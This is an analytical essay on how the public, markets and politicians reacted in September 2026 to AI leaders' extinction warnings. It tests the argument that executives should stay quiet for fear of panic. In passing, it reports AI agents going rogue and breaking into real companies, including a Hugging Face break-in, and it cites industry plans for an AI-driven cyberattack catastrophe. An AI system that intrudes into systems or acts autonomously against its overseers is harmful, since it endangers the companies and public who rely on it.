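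Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey who has introduced bills on AI oversight, was watching his daughter play field hockey when two parents asked him, "What is going on?" Others sent him the Journal's original story about Coxon and wanted to know what Congress was doing. A Miami pastor got questions at a Bible study. Nobody seems to have published a count of calls or letters to Congress, so the evidence that the public pressed its politicians is anecdotal. Politicians did respond. Within two days Senator Ted Cruz, who usually argues for beating China in the AI race, had called the risks frightening and said that guardrails were needed. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch.

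Almost all of this is milling, including the Wikipedia traffic, which came from people checking the warning on their own. The people involved may have been afraid, but none of them set aside their ties to others or made their own situation worse. The donors went further and took protective action, although donating to a research group does not protect anyone by itself.

As in other emergencies, checking with others also gave people reasons to calm down. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent her friends a clip of Coxon's television interview. Some agreed with her, and others thought she was being the "weird friend". Sean Byrnes, who coaches start-up executives, spoke to about a dozen chief executives at an event in the Bay Area that Thursday, and none of them took the threat to humanity seriously.

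Some businesses did take practical steps. Staff at Ketryx, which sells compliance software to makers of medical devices, decided over a team dinner to review all their risk-management systems after about half of their customers raised worries about AI that week. A vice president at the security company Quest Software said customers who once assumed nobody would target them had begun preparing for a break-in. He cited both the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic posts as causes. Companies may have focused on hackers rather than a global catastrophe because they know how to prepare for hackers.

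The nearest thing to flight came from inside the industry. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. This account is second-hand, and it is unclear how many people he meant. Looking for a house in the country over several months is also very different from fleeing. If thousands of people did it at once, they might cause a run on rural houses, but there is no sign that this happened.

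The Journal's reporters were looking for alarm and found it in churches, group chats and boardrooms, but they described no hoarding, rush to withdraw cash or disorder. A queue outside a bank would have been much bigger news than a Bible study, so its absence from their reporting is moderately good evidence that there wasn't one, though only for that first week.

### The polls

Politico commissioned the best-known poll of the period from Public First, a London research firm, which questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. Of these, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, a total of 63 per cent (Blaze Media, *Poll*, 2026). Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). The margin of error was about 2.2 points.

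The earlier polls asked different questions, so comparing this figure with theirs would not reliably show the effect of the warnings.

| Fieldwork | Pollster | What people were asked about | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
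| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | The Argument | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico | The risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Android Central reported the first of these polls, and YouGov published the second. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported the third, which comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

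The answers fell from 53 to 27 per cent between October and June while AI became more capable, but people had probably not grown calmer. A voter who gives extinction a one-in-ten chance could accurately tell The Argument that it isn't likely, Public First that the risk is moderate, and Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned. She could appear unworried in June and worried in September without having changed her mind. These polls can't establish SmarterArticles' claim that the September warnings moved the numbers and that belief "rose on cue".

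Polls that repeated a question word for word are better evidence, and their results changed little. Reuters/Ipsos found in September that 39 per cent of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, a change of up to four points could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Both questions were about AI in general, so fear of extinction could have risen more sharply.

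YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the longest series on extinction itself. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Other news during those three years may explain some of the change. Politics also seems to have influenced who became worried, so the warnings are unlikely to have frightened everyone in the same way.

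People wanted fairly moderate action. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent favoured pausing AI development and 31 per cent favoured carrying on. Quinnipiac's respondents preferred slowing development to stopping it by 47 per cent to 30. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll taken from 16 to 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In a late September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

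Supporting a slowdown is a political opinion, and it meets only one criterion on the checklist for panic, which is that a great many people share it. It would be odd to call it panic when the heads of three AI companies had just taken the same position. People also didn't simply take their worries from the headlines. After weeks of news about rogue AI agents, 52 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI acting on its own. That fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that talk of catastrophe doesn't distract people from other concerns.

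Most people also seem to have thought the warnings were sincere, even though they did not trust the people who gave them. Only 26 per cent of respondents in the Politico poll thought the warnings were a marketing stunt, but 74 per cent of those Quinnipiac polled had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Concern about AI may be shallow. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Nobody seems to have repeated that question since the warnings. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, worried mostly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. When the film *The Terminator* came up, he added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", which is low efficacy in the terms of Witte's model.

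SmarterArticles goes further and argues that nothing happened, and that people read the warnings and went back to their chatbots. Its main evidence is a protest of about 300 people in London, which it calls the largest ever held specifically about AI safety. But the protest was on 28 February, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it doesn't show how people reacted to him. The evidence on chatbots is also old. Pew found earlier in 2026 that about half of American adults had used one at some point, up by nearly half since 2024. It is unknown whether anybody used them less in September.

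Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, describes a later online poll of 1,800 Russian adults, held from 3 to 6 November. It says over 60 per cent thought fears of AI escaping human control were justified, although the figures it gives, 18 and 41 per cent, add up to 59. Older Russians were more worried, with 68 per cent of those over 60 calling the fears justified against 49 per cent of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, younger Americans were more worried. The Russian poll had no earlier round for comparison, so it can't show whether the American warnings had any influence there.

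### Shares on Monday 14 September

Investors were the one group with a clear reason to hurry, and AI shares fell around the world when markets opened after Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) reported that an index of American chipmakers was down 6 per cent in early trading. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7 per cent in Tokyo, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026).

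The market as a whole fell only slightly. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed 0.48 per cent lower and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 0.56 per cent lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Even those falls had other causes. Oil was above $105 a barrel, long-term bond yields had climbed, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates two days later.

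Investors also distinguished between companies that stood to lose and those that stood to gain, which people in acute fear don't usually do. Nvidia fell by more than 3 per cent, but Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose because they might profit from spending less on chips and data centres. Software companies whose shares had fallen on fears of AI competition recovered some ground, and Intuit, which makes tax software, gained 5.6 per cent. That morning more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell.

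Investors were pricing in a slower AI race, which would cut spending on chips, and not extinction, which no share can hedge against. SoftBank's shares had another reason to fall, since Altman had said that OpenAI would probably delay going public until 2027.

This was also not a run like the one that destroyed Silicon Valley Bank, because Nvidia can keep selling chips even if its share price falls. A real slowdown could do more damage. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, pointed out that AI companies would still owe money on their leases, debts and power contracts if demand grew more slowly than they had planned. An executive could reasonably worry about that cost of the policy Amodei was recommending, but it wouldn't come from public panic.

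### "Panic" in the headlines

That week, the Journal wrote that panic about the existential threat of AI appeared to have spread across mainstream America. Vox ran an article titled "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". VandeHei and Allen wrote that the AI labs were "in full panic".

The Journal article described questions, book sales and dinner conversations, and it also noted that many executives weren't panicking. Landymore's headline called most Americans "terrified", but the poll had asked how large people thought the risk was, not how they felt about it. Someone can see a moderate risk of a disaster someday without being terrified. VandeHei and Allen described political worry among the companies rather than panic among the public. The companies feared that both parties would rush to stop AI before the November elections.

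An executive who reads such headlines could easily conclude that frank talk had caused the panic he feared. A police force or a ministry might conclude the same, giving later officials a precedent for staying quiet.

Andrew Sharp, who writes about technology and sport, had a better complaint. In *Some of All Fears* (2026), he called it "ridiculous and irresponsible" for AI leaders to talk as they do. He thought millions of people too busy with jobs and families to follow the subject were understandably "freaked out". He also gave reasons to doubt the warnings: Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI thought in 2019 that GPT-2, a feeble text generator by later standards, was too dangerous to release; banks keep offline backups that a rogue AI couldn't reach; and nuclear launches require several humans.

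Sharp doesn't predict a panic, and his objection doesn't depend on one. He is right to be angry if the fears are baseless, because any distress the warnings caused was then for nothing. But if the fears are well founded, people can't learn of the danger without some distress. So his complaint depends mostly on whether the warnings are true, and researchers have no consensus on that. Axios, which took the warnings seriously, conceded that they are vague and impossible to validate.

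We can't tell from September's data how much distress the warnings caused. Pollsters asked about concern, and a person can be very concerned and still sleep well. Nobody seems to have published figures on helpline calls, anxiety symptoms or prescriptions for the weeks after the warnings. Even the counsellor in the Journal's article was talking about her friends, not her patients. After Three Mile Island and the false alert in Hawaii, researchers found real distress that for most people did not last. Something similar seems likely here, at least among people who were already anxious.

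### Warnings or break-ins?

There is no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the reaction came from the warnings rather than the incidents before them. The Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed Washington. Anthropic published a report on the misuse of its models on 10 September, in the middle of the same week. Voters were also angry about data centres, and candidates were campaigning on the issue.

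A rough comparison with earlier warnings suggests that the incidents mattered a good deal. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had resigned for similar reasons in February. In March the film-maker Daniel Roher released a documentary on the dangers of AI, which had less impact than he had expected. Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years. Soares, who had been giving them for longer, remarked that the message had "never broken containment until now". These people described much the same dangers in spring as in September, but by September the public had also read about AI systems breaking into real companies.

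The comparison is loose, because Coxon's thread was also unusually blunt and Hubinger's reply gave a numerical estimate of the danger. It still bears on the fear of panic. If warnings alarm people much more after a visible incident, an executive who waits for an incident before speaking will cause more alarm than by speaking earlier.

In September people faced frank warnings and frightening events together, which was a harder test than a warning on a quiet day, and they still mostly read, argued and answered polls. But most of the evidence covers only the first three weeks. A moral panic can take years to develop, and campaigns against AI companies might yet turn into one. And since no warning said where or when anything would happen, September offers little evidence of how people would react to a specific one.

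### The attack on Altman's home

The most serious act connected with fear of AI happened five months earlier, on 10 April 2026. At about four in the morning, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to the Associated Press article *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of travelling from Texas to kill Altman, and the state charges include two counts of attempted murder. He had not yet appeared in court when the agency reported the charges.

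Investigators say he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the document also appeared to list other AI chief executives. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, said he had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, and the group had flagged one as ambiguous.

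The argument about blame began within days. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers", his word for people who warn of extreme outcomes, should look hard at what they had helped to incite. Others replied that AI executives had issued such warnings themselves. Altman was one of those executives, and he didn't withdraw his warnings after the attack. Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026) quotes a blog post in which he called fear and anxiety about AI justified and also asked for calmer rhetoric.

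If the prosecutors are right, one frightened man carried out the attack after travelling a long way towards the supposed danger, which is very unlike mass panic. The FBI called the attack planned and targeted. It happened before September's warnings, so they can't have caused it, although the industry had been talking about extinction since at least 2023.

It still matters to anyone deciding how to speak, because one person can commit violence alone. If 100 million people hear a warning and one in 50 million responds by trying to kill somebody, there will be two attacks, and no opinion poll would detect the attackers. Most research on fear appeals describes the average listener, so it is no guide to them either. Warnings about AI also give a would-be attacker someone to blame, as the stone-throwers in Goiânia had, because the danger comes from named companies with well-known chief executives.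 Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, didn't think that safety researchers were to blame, but he said that people can mistake arguments about very high stakes for a justification of extreme acts, and that preventing this takes continuous effort.

If 17 per cent of American adults really believe that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, that is about 45 million people. Very few of them have attacked anyone. There are too few cases to tell whether frank wording makes an attack more likely than vague wording does, or whether a man like the one the prosecutors describe would have found a motive elsewhere.

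Other threats in the same period had more to do with data centres. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a data centre in his district. He found a note under the doormat reading "No data centers". Police gave no motive. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton, which tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Residents who oppose data centres complain mainly of power bills and noise, and companies would still face that anger if they said nothing about extinction.

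## The argument for executive silence, premise by premise

AI companies have begun to plan for public anger on a much larger scale. Curi (2026) reported on 9 October, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing how voters and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

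The planners expect people to blame the companies and Trump, and Democrats in Congress to move fast to shut AI down, so these plans don't show that AI leaders fear a panicking public. Much of the preparation consists of educating members of Congress now, so that the companies can influence the laws that would follow. The plans also deal with the aftermath of a catastrophe, while the usual argument for silence is about how people would react to a warning.

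### What executives have said about frightening people

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has objected several times to frightening talk about AI. In March 2026, asked about Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon, he said "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (Ma, 2026) gives one of his reasons, that predictions of mass unemployment will have done harm if they put graduates off software engineering and America turns out to need more engineers. In September, after Coxon's resignation, he told CBS News that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was zero and that scaring people was "irresponsible" (Financial Express, *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*).

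Huang says the warnings are wrong and harmful, but he doesn't name panic among the harms. He also has a financial reason to object, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, but he may still be right about the engineers.

Altman's remark "I don't want to go too doomer here" sounds more like self-censorship. He made it to Axios just before addressing a G20 meeting in North Carolina, when OpenAI was about to release its Astra model. But in the same interview, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, he predicted that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and said the industry was sailing in unknown waters. He then told the meeting that OpenAI wanted to be accurate and to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism. Whether he was softening his view depends on whether he privately thinks a catastrophe is likely.

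Amodei has used the word "panic" while giving a warning. In CBS News' *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*, he accused the industry of lying to people about the dangers. He then said the speed of progress "doesn't mean we need to panic today" but was a sign that companies should slow down.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, comes closest to making a panic argument. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He blamed politicians who gain from amplifying fear before an election, and he told AI companies to stop "making the public afraid that they're doing a bad job". He also said that companies that can't make their products safe should step aside.

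No head of an AI company seems to have said publicly that they hold back for fear of panic. That is weak evidence that none do, since someone who kept quiet for that reason would be unlikely to announce it. Trump, for example, admitted to playing down the coronavirus only in interviews for a book.

The main evidence that executives hold back is Coxon's claim, quoted by Axios, that many of them do so in the press "to sound sensible". This is one man's account of unrecorded conversations. Journalists who have questioned many AI leaders privately give it some support. Their article about engineered pathogens, Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, aims to state bluntly what AI's builders say in private "and, in more careful ways, publicly". But Coxon didn't attribute this caution to fear of panic. People who want to sound sensible are afraid of embarrassment, which is also why Yudkowsky thought people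 hesitate when they see smoke.

The executives haven't been silent, either. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. Two months later Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. So the dispute is about how frankly they speak. A frank warning says how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and many well-known statements give only part of this information. The quotations in the first three rows come from The Washington Times (2026).

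| Statement | How likely | How bad |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2026: navigating the risks "could go very wrong" | Not stated | Vague |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, 2026: "no one is prepared" for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence | Not stated | Vague |
| Amodei, 2025: advanced AI could have catastrophic consequences | 25% | Anything from severe job losses to loss of human control |
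| Hubinger, 2026: AI could kill all humans within ten years | Over 10% | Explicit |

Pachocki has been blunter elsewhere. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands what is at stake. But of these four, only Hubinger, who doesn't run a company, gave both a probability and a clear outcome.

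### Four premises

Nobody in the industry seems to have set out the whole argument from panic to silence. A fair reconstruction has four premises:

1. Frank warnings would cause mass panic.
2. The panic would do more harm than leaving the public uninformed.
3. If executives kept quiet, the panic would not happen.
4. No more careful way of speaking would avoid it.

Silence here includes saying much less than one believes. The argument fails if any premise is false, although someone could repair it by replacing panic with a different harm.

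### Would frank warnings cause mass panic?

Over-reactions support the case for silence better than nightclub fires do. At Three Mile Island and Silicon Valley Bank, people acted on alarming news about something they couldn't inspect, and each had a reason to move before the others. An AI executive's warning would also concern something people can't inspect, and they couldn't dismiss the executive as a crank. The calm of September 2026 is limited evidence against this argument, because the bluntest statements came from employees, not chief executives.

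A general warning gives most people no reason to hurry, so mass panic, in either the narrow or the everyday sense, is very unlikely to follow. A specific warning, such as one giving the date of an attack on the payment system, could set off a run on cash, but very few of the statements executives are deciding how to word are that specific.

Research on fires and storms also found that people in danger help one another, but that finding may not carry over to AI. The differences between AI and a fire make panic less likely, though they may increase the risk of other trouble.

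| How AI differs from a fire | Why panic is less likely | What may be worse |
|---|---|---|
| The danger builds over years | Nobody has to act within minutes | Worry can last for years, with no all-clear |
| Nobody can see it | People have no flames to run from | They depend on experts and rumour |
| Experts dispute it | Listeners can find reasons to stay calm | Neighbours disagree about whether they are in danger at all |
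| There is nowhere to flee | Nobody competes for an exit | People may feel helpless |
| The companies that create the danger announce it | Listeners may suspect marketing | They have somebody to blame |

### Disasters with someone to blame

Sociologists who study technological disasters (those caused by companies or governments) have described most of the problems in the right-hand column. On 26 February 1972, a dam made of coal waste burst above Buffalo Creek in West Virginia. The flood killed 125 people and left about 4,000 homeless. Employees of the mining company had watched the water rise overnight, but the company gave residents no warning and sent away deputy sheriffs who had come to help with an evacuation.

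In *Everything in Its Path* (1976), the sociologist Kai Erikson described many survivors as still anxious, numb and cut off from one another long after the flood. He attributed this partly to the loss of their community, because the authorities had scattered neighbours among trailer camps. Erikson came to Buffalo Creek through the law firm that was suing the company, and the firm's clients may have suffered more than other residents. His later book, *A New Species of Trouble* (1994), extended the argument to chemical leaks and radiation. People can't see these dangers or tell when they are over, so the fear has no natural end.

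Neighbours often become a kind of healing community after a storm, but after contamination they argue over how bad it is, who is to blame and who deserves compensation. In the 1990s, the environmental sociologist William Freudenburg called the result a "corrosive community". He also revived the old word "recreancy" for institutions' failure to do a job that people rely on them to do. In a 1993 study of attitudes to a proposed nuclear waste site, he found that trust in the responsible institutions predicted people's views much better than their age, income or ideology did.

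Other researchers have found the same kind of lasting trouble. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Steven Picou and his colleagues found high levels of stress in the fishing town of Cordova years later, and they linked much of it to the lawsuit over damages, which lasted until 2008. Andrew Baum and his colleagues found raised stress hormones in small samples of residents near Three Mile Island more than a year after the accident, although the President's Commission had called the public's distress short-lived.

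Not all disaster researchers accept the division between natural and technological disasters. Quarantelli preferred to study disasters without sorting them by cause. Hurricane Katrina left bitter distrust because government levees had failed. The deciding factor is probably whether survivors think somebody is at fault, as they certainly would after an AI catastrophe.

In the cases Erikson and Freudenburg studied, suspicion and quarrels lasted for years, so no one can confidently predict that the public would pull together. But much of the suspicion arose because institutions had failed to prevent the danger, hadn't mentioned it, or had played it down. An executive who keeps quiet for fear of the public's reaction risks creating the same suspicion.

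Erikson and Freudenburg also mostly studied people who had already been harmed, rather than people who had only been warned. A closer case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. On 17 May 1980, federal officials told residents that 11 of 36 people tested had damaged chromosomes. On 19 May, residents held two federal officials in the homeowners' association office for several hours. On 21 May, President Carter declared an emergency, and the government arranged to move about 700 families. Scientists soon criticised the chromosome study for lacking a proper control group.

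The residents at Love Canal weren't panicking. They acted together and had a clear demand, and nobody got hurt. They had also spent two years in houses they couldn't sell. But holding officials against their will is serious, and a poorly supported finding about an invisible danger helped cause it. For an executive worried about warnings, a response like this is a more realistic concern than a stampede.

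### Would panic do more harm than ignorance?

The public may seem to lose very little by not being told. Ordinary people can't make an AI system safe, so a frightening warning upsets them now for a benefit that may never come. A warning could also hurt the economy. *After the AI Crash* (2026), published by Vanderbilt University, warns that the economy relies so heavily on AI investment that a market correction could resemble the 2008 recession.

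According to Axios' article on pathogens, 272 researchers estimated on average a 12 per cent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, which they defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, and frank warnings led to laws that cut its probability from 12 to 11.9 per cent, the warnings would save 1,000 lives on average. If the warnings also carried a 1 per cent chance of a panic that killed 10,000 people, more than fifty times the toll at Bethnal Green, the panic would kill 100 people on average. On these rough figures, silence is better only if the warnings reduce the probability of catastrophe by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

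The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that warnings reduce the danger, when they might increase it. Describing AI as overwhelmingly powerful can attract money and persuade governments that they must develop it first. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that frightening talk reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, which helps them raise funds. Trump has responded to the warnings by insisting that whoever wins at AI wins everything. If the warnings mainly speed up the race, an executive has good reason to be careful with them, but that reason is not the risk of panic.

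The comparison should also include the later effects of silence. Executives who kept quiet would postpone the public's alarm until something went wrong, which the planners Curi describes expect to happen soon. People would then learn of the danger from the event, and might soon learn that the companies had expected it. After Fukushima, the discovery that officials had withheld forecasts probably did more damage than the extra radiation.

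People may also have a right to know, whatever the consequences. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling a passenger before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Most passengers would want to hear that, and they could leave the plane. People who hear the same about AI can only press others to slow it down, so the information is less useful to them, though it still has some use because most of them can vote.

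### Would silence work?

Executives do influence how alarmed people become. Coxon's post spread widely, but Axios describes it as "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed it. If senior people had stayed quiet or calmly disagreed, fewer people might have believed Coxon. In early 2020, reassurance persuaded some Fox News viewers and harmed them.

But executives can't keep the subject quiet by themselves. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024). In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development (Fortune, 2026).

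If each of those 1,100 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of speaking out as bluntly as Coxon in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about two in three. The decisions aren't really independent, because resignations tend to follow one another, and most employees are probably more cautious than those who sign letters. But the industry has far more than 1,100 employees.

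Securities law also makes silence harder. A company that sells shares to the American public has to disclose the main risks to investors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale lists "existential risks to humanity" among its major risk factors. Anyone can read a prospectus, so the company would gain little by saying less on television.

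Each company would also need its rivals, academics and former employees to stay quiet, including about incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. If somebody talked, the silence itself would become news. Coxon's thread may have alarmed people partly because he described executives who were more frightened than they let on.

### Is there no more careful way to speak?

A cautious executive might say that careful wording always gets lost when a statement reaches the public. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent, but he has also said that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Newspapers repeat the percentage much more often than the caveat. The Axios article also gives an estimate of 99.99 per cent from the researcher Roman Yampolskiy.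 Listeners can't easily tell whom to believe, and an executive might conclude that any number would mislead them.

However, the premise is that no careful way of speaking would do, so one good example is enough to refute it. Amodei offers one in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, where he explains that he used to give a single probability but now prefers to describe different paths. He says the chance of disaster is very low if the industry takes the right path, but could be higher than 10 per cent if it takes the wrong one. This gives listeners a reason to think choices matter, in line with the research on fear appeals.

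It also leaves out how likely each path is. Suppose Amodei thought the risk was 2 per cent on the right path and 18 per cent on the wrong one. If the two paths were equally likely, the overall risk would be 10 per cent. If he thought the industry had only a one in four chance of taking the right path, it would be 14 per cent. A listener who hears only about the paths can't tell which of these he believes. An executive could fix this by also saying how likely she thinks the right path is.

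GZERO Media, which covers global politics, argues in a commentary that AI leaders use exaggerated language and should give more concrete warnings, about bioweapons and cyberattacks instead of the apocalypse. Leaders who believe those are the main dangers should take that advice, but a leader who thinks extinction is a real possibility can't follow it without hiding her view. She could still describe how an attack might lead to something worse.

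Biologists have shown that the people developing a technology can warn about it carefully. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about the possible dangers of recombinant DNA, a new way of joining genes from different organisms. They named the kinds of experiment that worried them and asked scientists everywhere to hold off on those experiments until they understood the risks better. Two years later the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the experiments at local universities for several months. It appointed a panel of residents, who recommended allowing the work under safeguards.

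The reaction to Berg's letter was political, and by most accounts the fears turned out to be exaggerated. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it. But the harm was a delay in research. The biologists had a much easier task than AI companies do, since few of them had money at stake and all of them could stop at once. Still, their example shows that a warning doesn't have to be either frightening or misleading.

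An executive can check whether she has been careful or has only softened her message by asking whether a listener would be surprised by what she tells her colleagues. If so, she has left out something important.

### Despair, violence, runs and lost trust

Someone who abandons the panic argument can still argue that frank warnings cause despair. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Knowing about the danger may only make life worse for a person who can do nothing about it.

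Doctors once made this argument about cancer. In 1961 Donald Oken found that about 90 per cent of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and his colleagues asked hospital doctors the same questions in the late 1970s, 97 per cent preferred to tell patients. The doctors who had kept quiet were right that the news can do terrible harm. A large Swedish study in 2012 found that the risk of suicide in the first week after a diagnosis was about twelve times the normal level, though suicide was still rare.

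Doctors responded by learning how to break bad news, and few would now go back to hiding it. But the case for telling a patient is stronger than the case for telling a television viewer, because a patient usually has decisions to make and hears the news from someone who will help with them. An executive can't sit down with every viewer, but she can say what her company is doing and what others could do. The risk of despair is a reason to take that kind of care and to be cautious about presenting a guess as inevitable.

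Lone violence is rarer and harder to prevent. An executive can reasonably avoid describing rivals as murderers, and she can say plainly that violence is wrong and would not make AI safer. But she can't remove the idea of extinction from public life by leaving it out of her speeches. Somebody who already believes that AI companies are hiding a threat to his life might also take their silence as confirmation, though this is only a guess.

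Runs come closest of any harm to justifying silence, but only for a short time. A company that discovers a flaw in payment software should first tell the people who can fix it, as security researchers normally do, but it should not keep the flaw secret indefinitely. General statements about AI mainly affect share prices, and an executive can limit the disorder by choosing when to speak. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, when the stock markets were shut, whether or not he chose the day for that reason. If investors then sell because they have learned that a business is riskier than they thought, the company suffers a loss, but that is hardly a reason to keep them ignorant.

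A loss of credibility should concern executives most, because it has arguably begun. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that an alarmist warning can also be an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation also sounds capable of everyday tasks such as email. He also notes that the open letter of March 2023 used similar language three and a half years earlier. VandeHei and Allen identify a simpler problem. When executives warn of catastrophe, many listeners ask why they are racing to build the technology.

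Staying quiet wouldn't show whether an executive's concern about AI is sincere. Vague warnings are the least credible, because nobody can check them and they sound the same whether or not the speaker means them. An executive would be more credible if she described what her company has seen in its own tests, said what would change her mind, and let outside evaluators publish their findings. Making a sacrifice, such as delaying a profitable product, would help even more, because a company that only wanted publicity would be less likely to do it.

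### Are AI executives in an elite panic?

Nothing public suggests that AI leaders are showing elite panic in Tierney's sense, which centres on fear of disorder and looting, though critics who suspect them of hiding the truth may accuse them of it. The planners in Curi's report expect legislators to pass laws, which is nearly the opposite of expecting public disorder.

Clarke and Chess's looser version fits a little better, since it includes elites who cause panic. Executives may have alarmed people, although most of those people didn't panic. Axios' article on frightening chief executives reports that several of them were privately nervous about a movement to "ban AI" before the 2028 election. Industries facing regulation often have this fear of losing a political argument.

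If executives did soften their warnings so that voters wouldn't demand a ban, they would deserve a harsher judgement than "elite panic" implies. They would be protecting their companies, whereas officials who withhold a warning for fear of panic are at least trying, however mistakenly, to protect the public. Coxon's claim doesn't show that executives have done this. Several have asked for regulation, though critics suspect they want rules that would suit their own companies.

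Better evidence about their motives could exist. It would include:

- notes or emails from the time when a company chose its wording, giving the public's reaction as a reason;
- AI executives' answers to the questions that Drury and his colleagues put to British police officers;
- "day after" plans that provide for withholding facts from the public or for controlling crowds;
- risk estimates that companies gave to investors or officials and that differ from what they told everyone else.

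Executives' emails that gave fear of panic as the reason for silence would support the charge of elite panic, while emails about polling or sales would point to self-interest. Congressional investigations and lawsuits sometimes force companies to release such documents. The surveys of police and emergency planners are a poor substitute for them, because AI executives have different jobs and much more money at stake.
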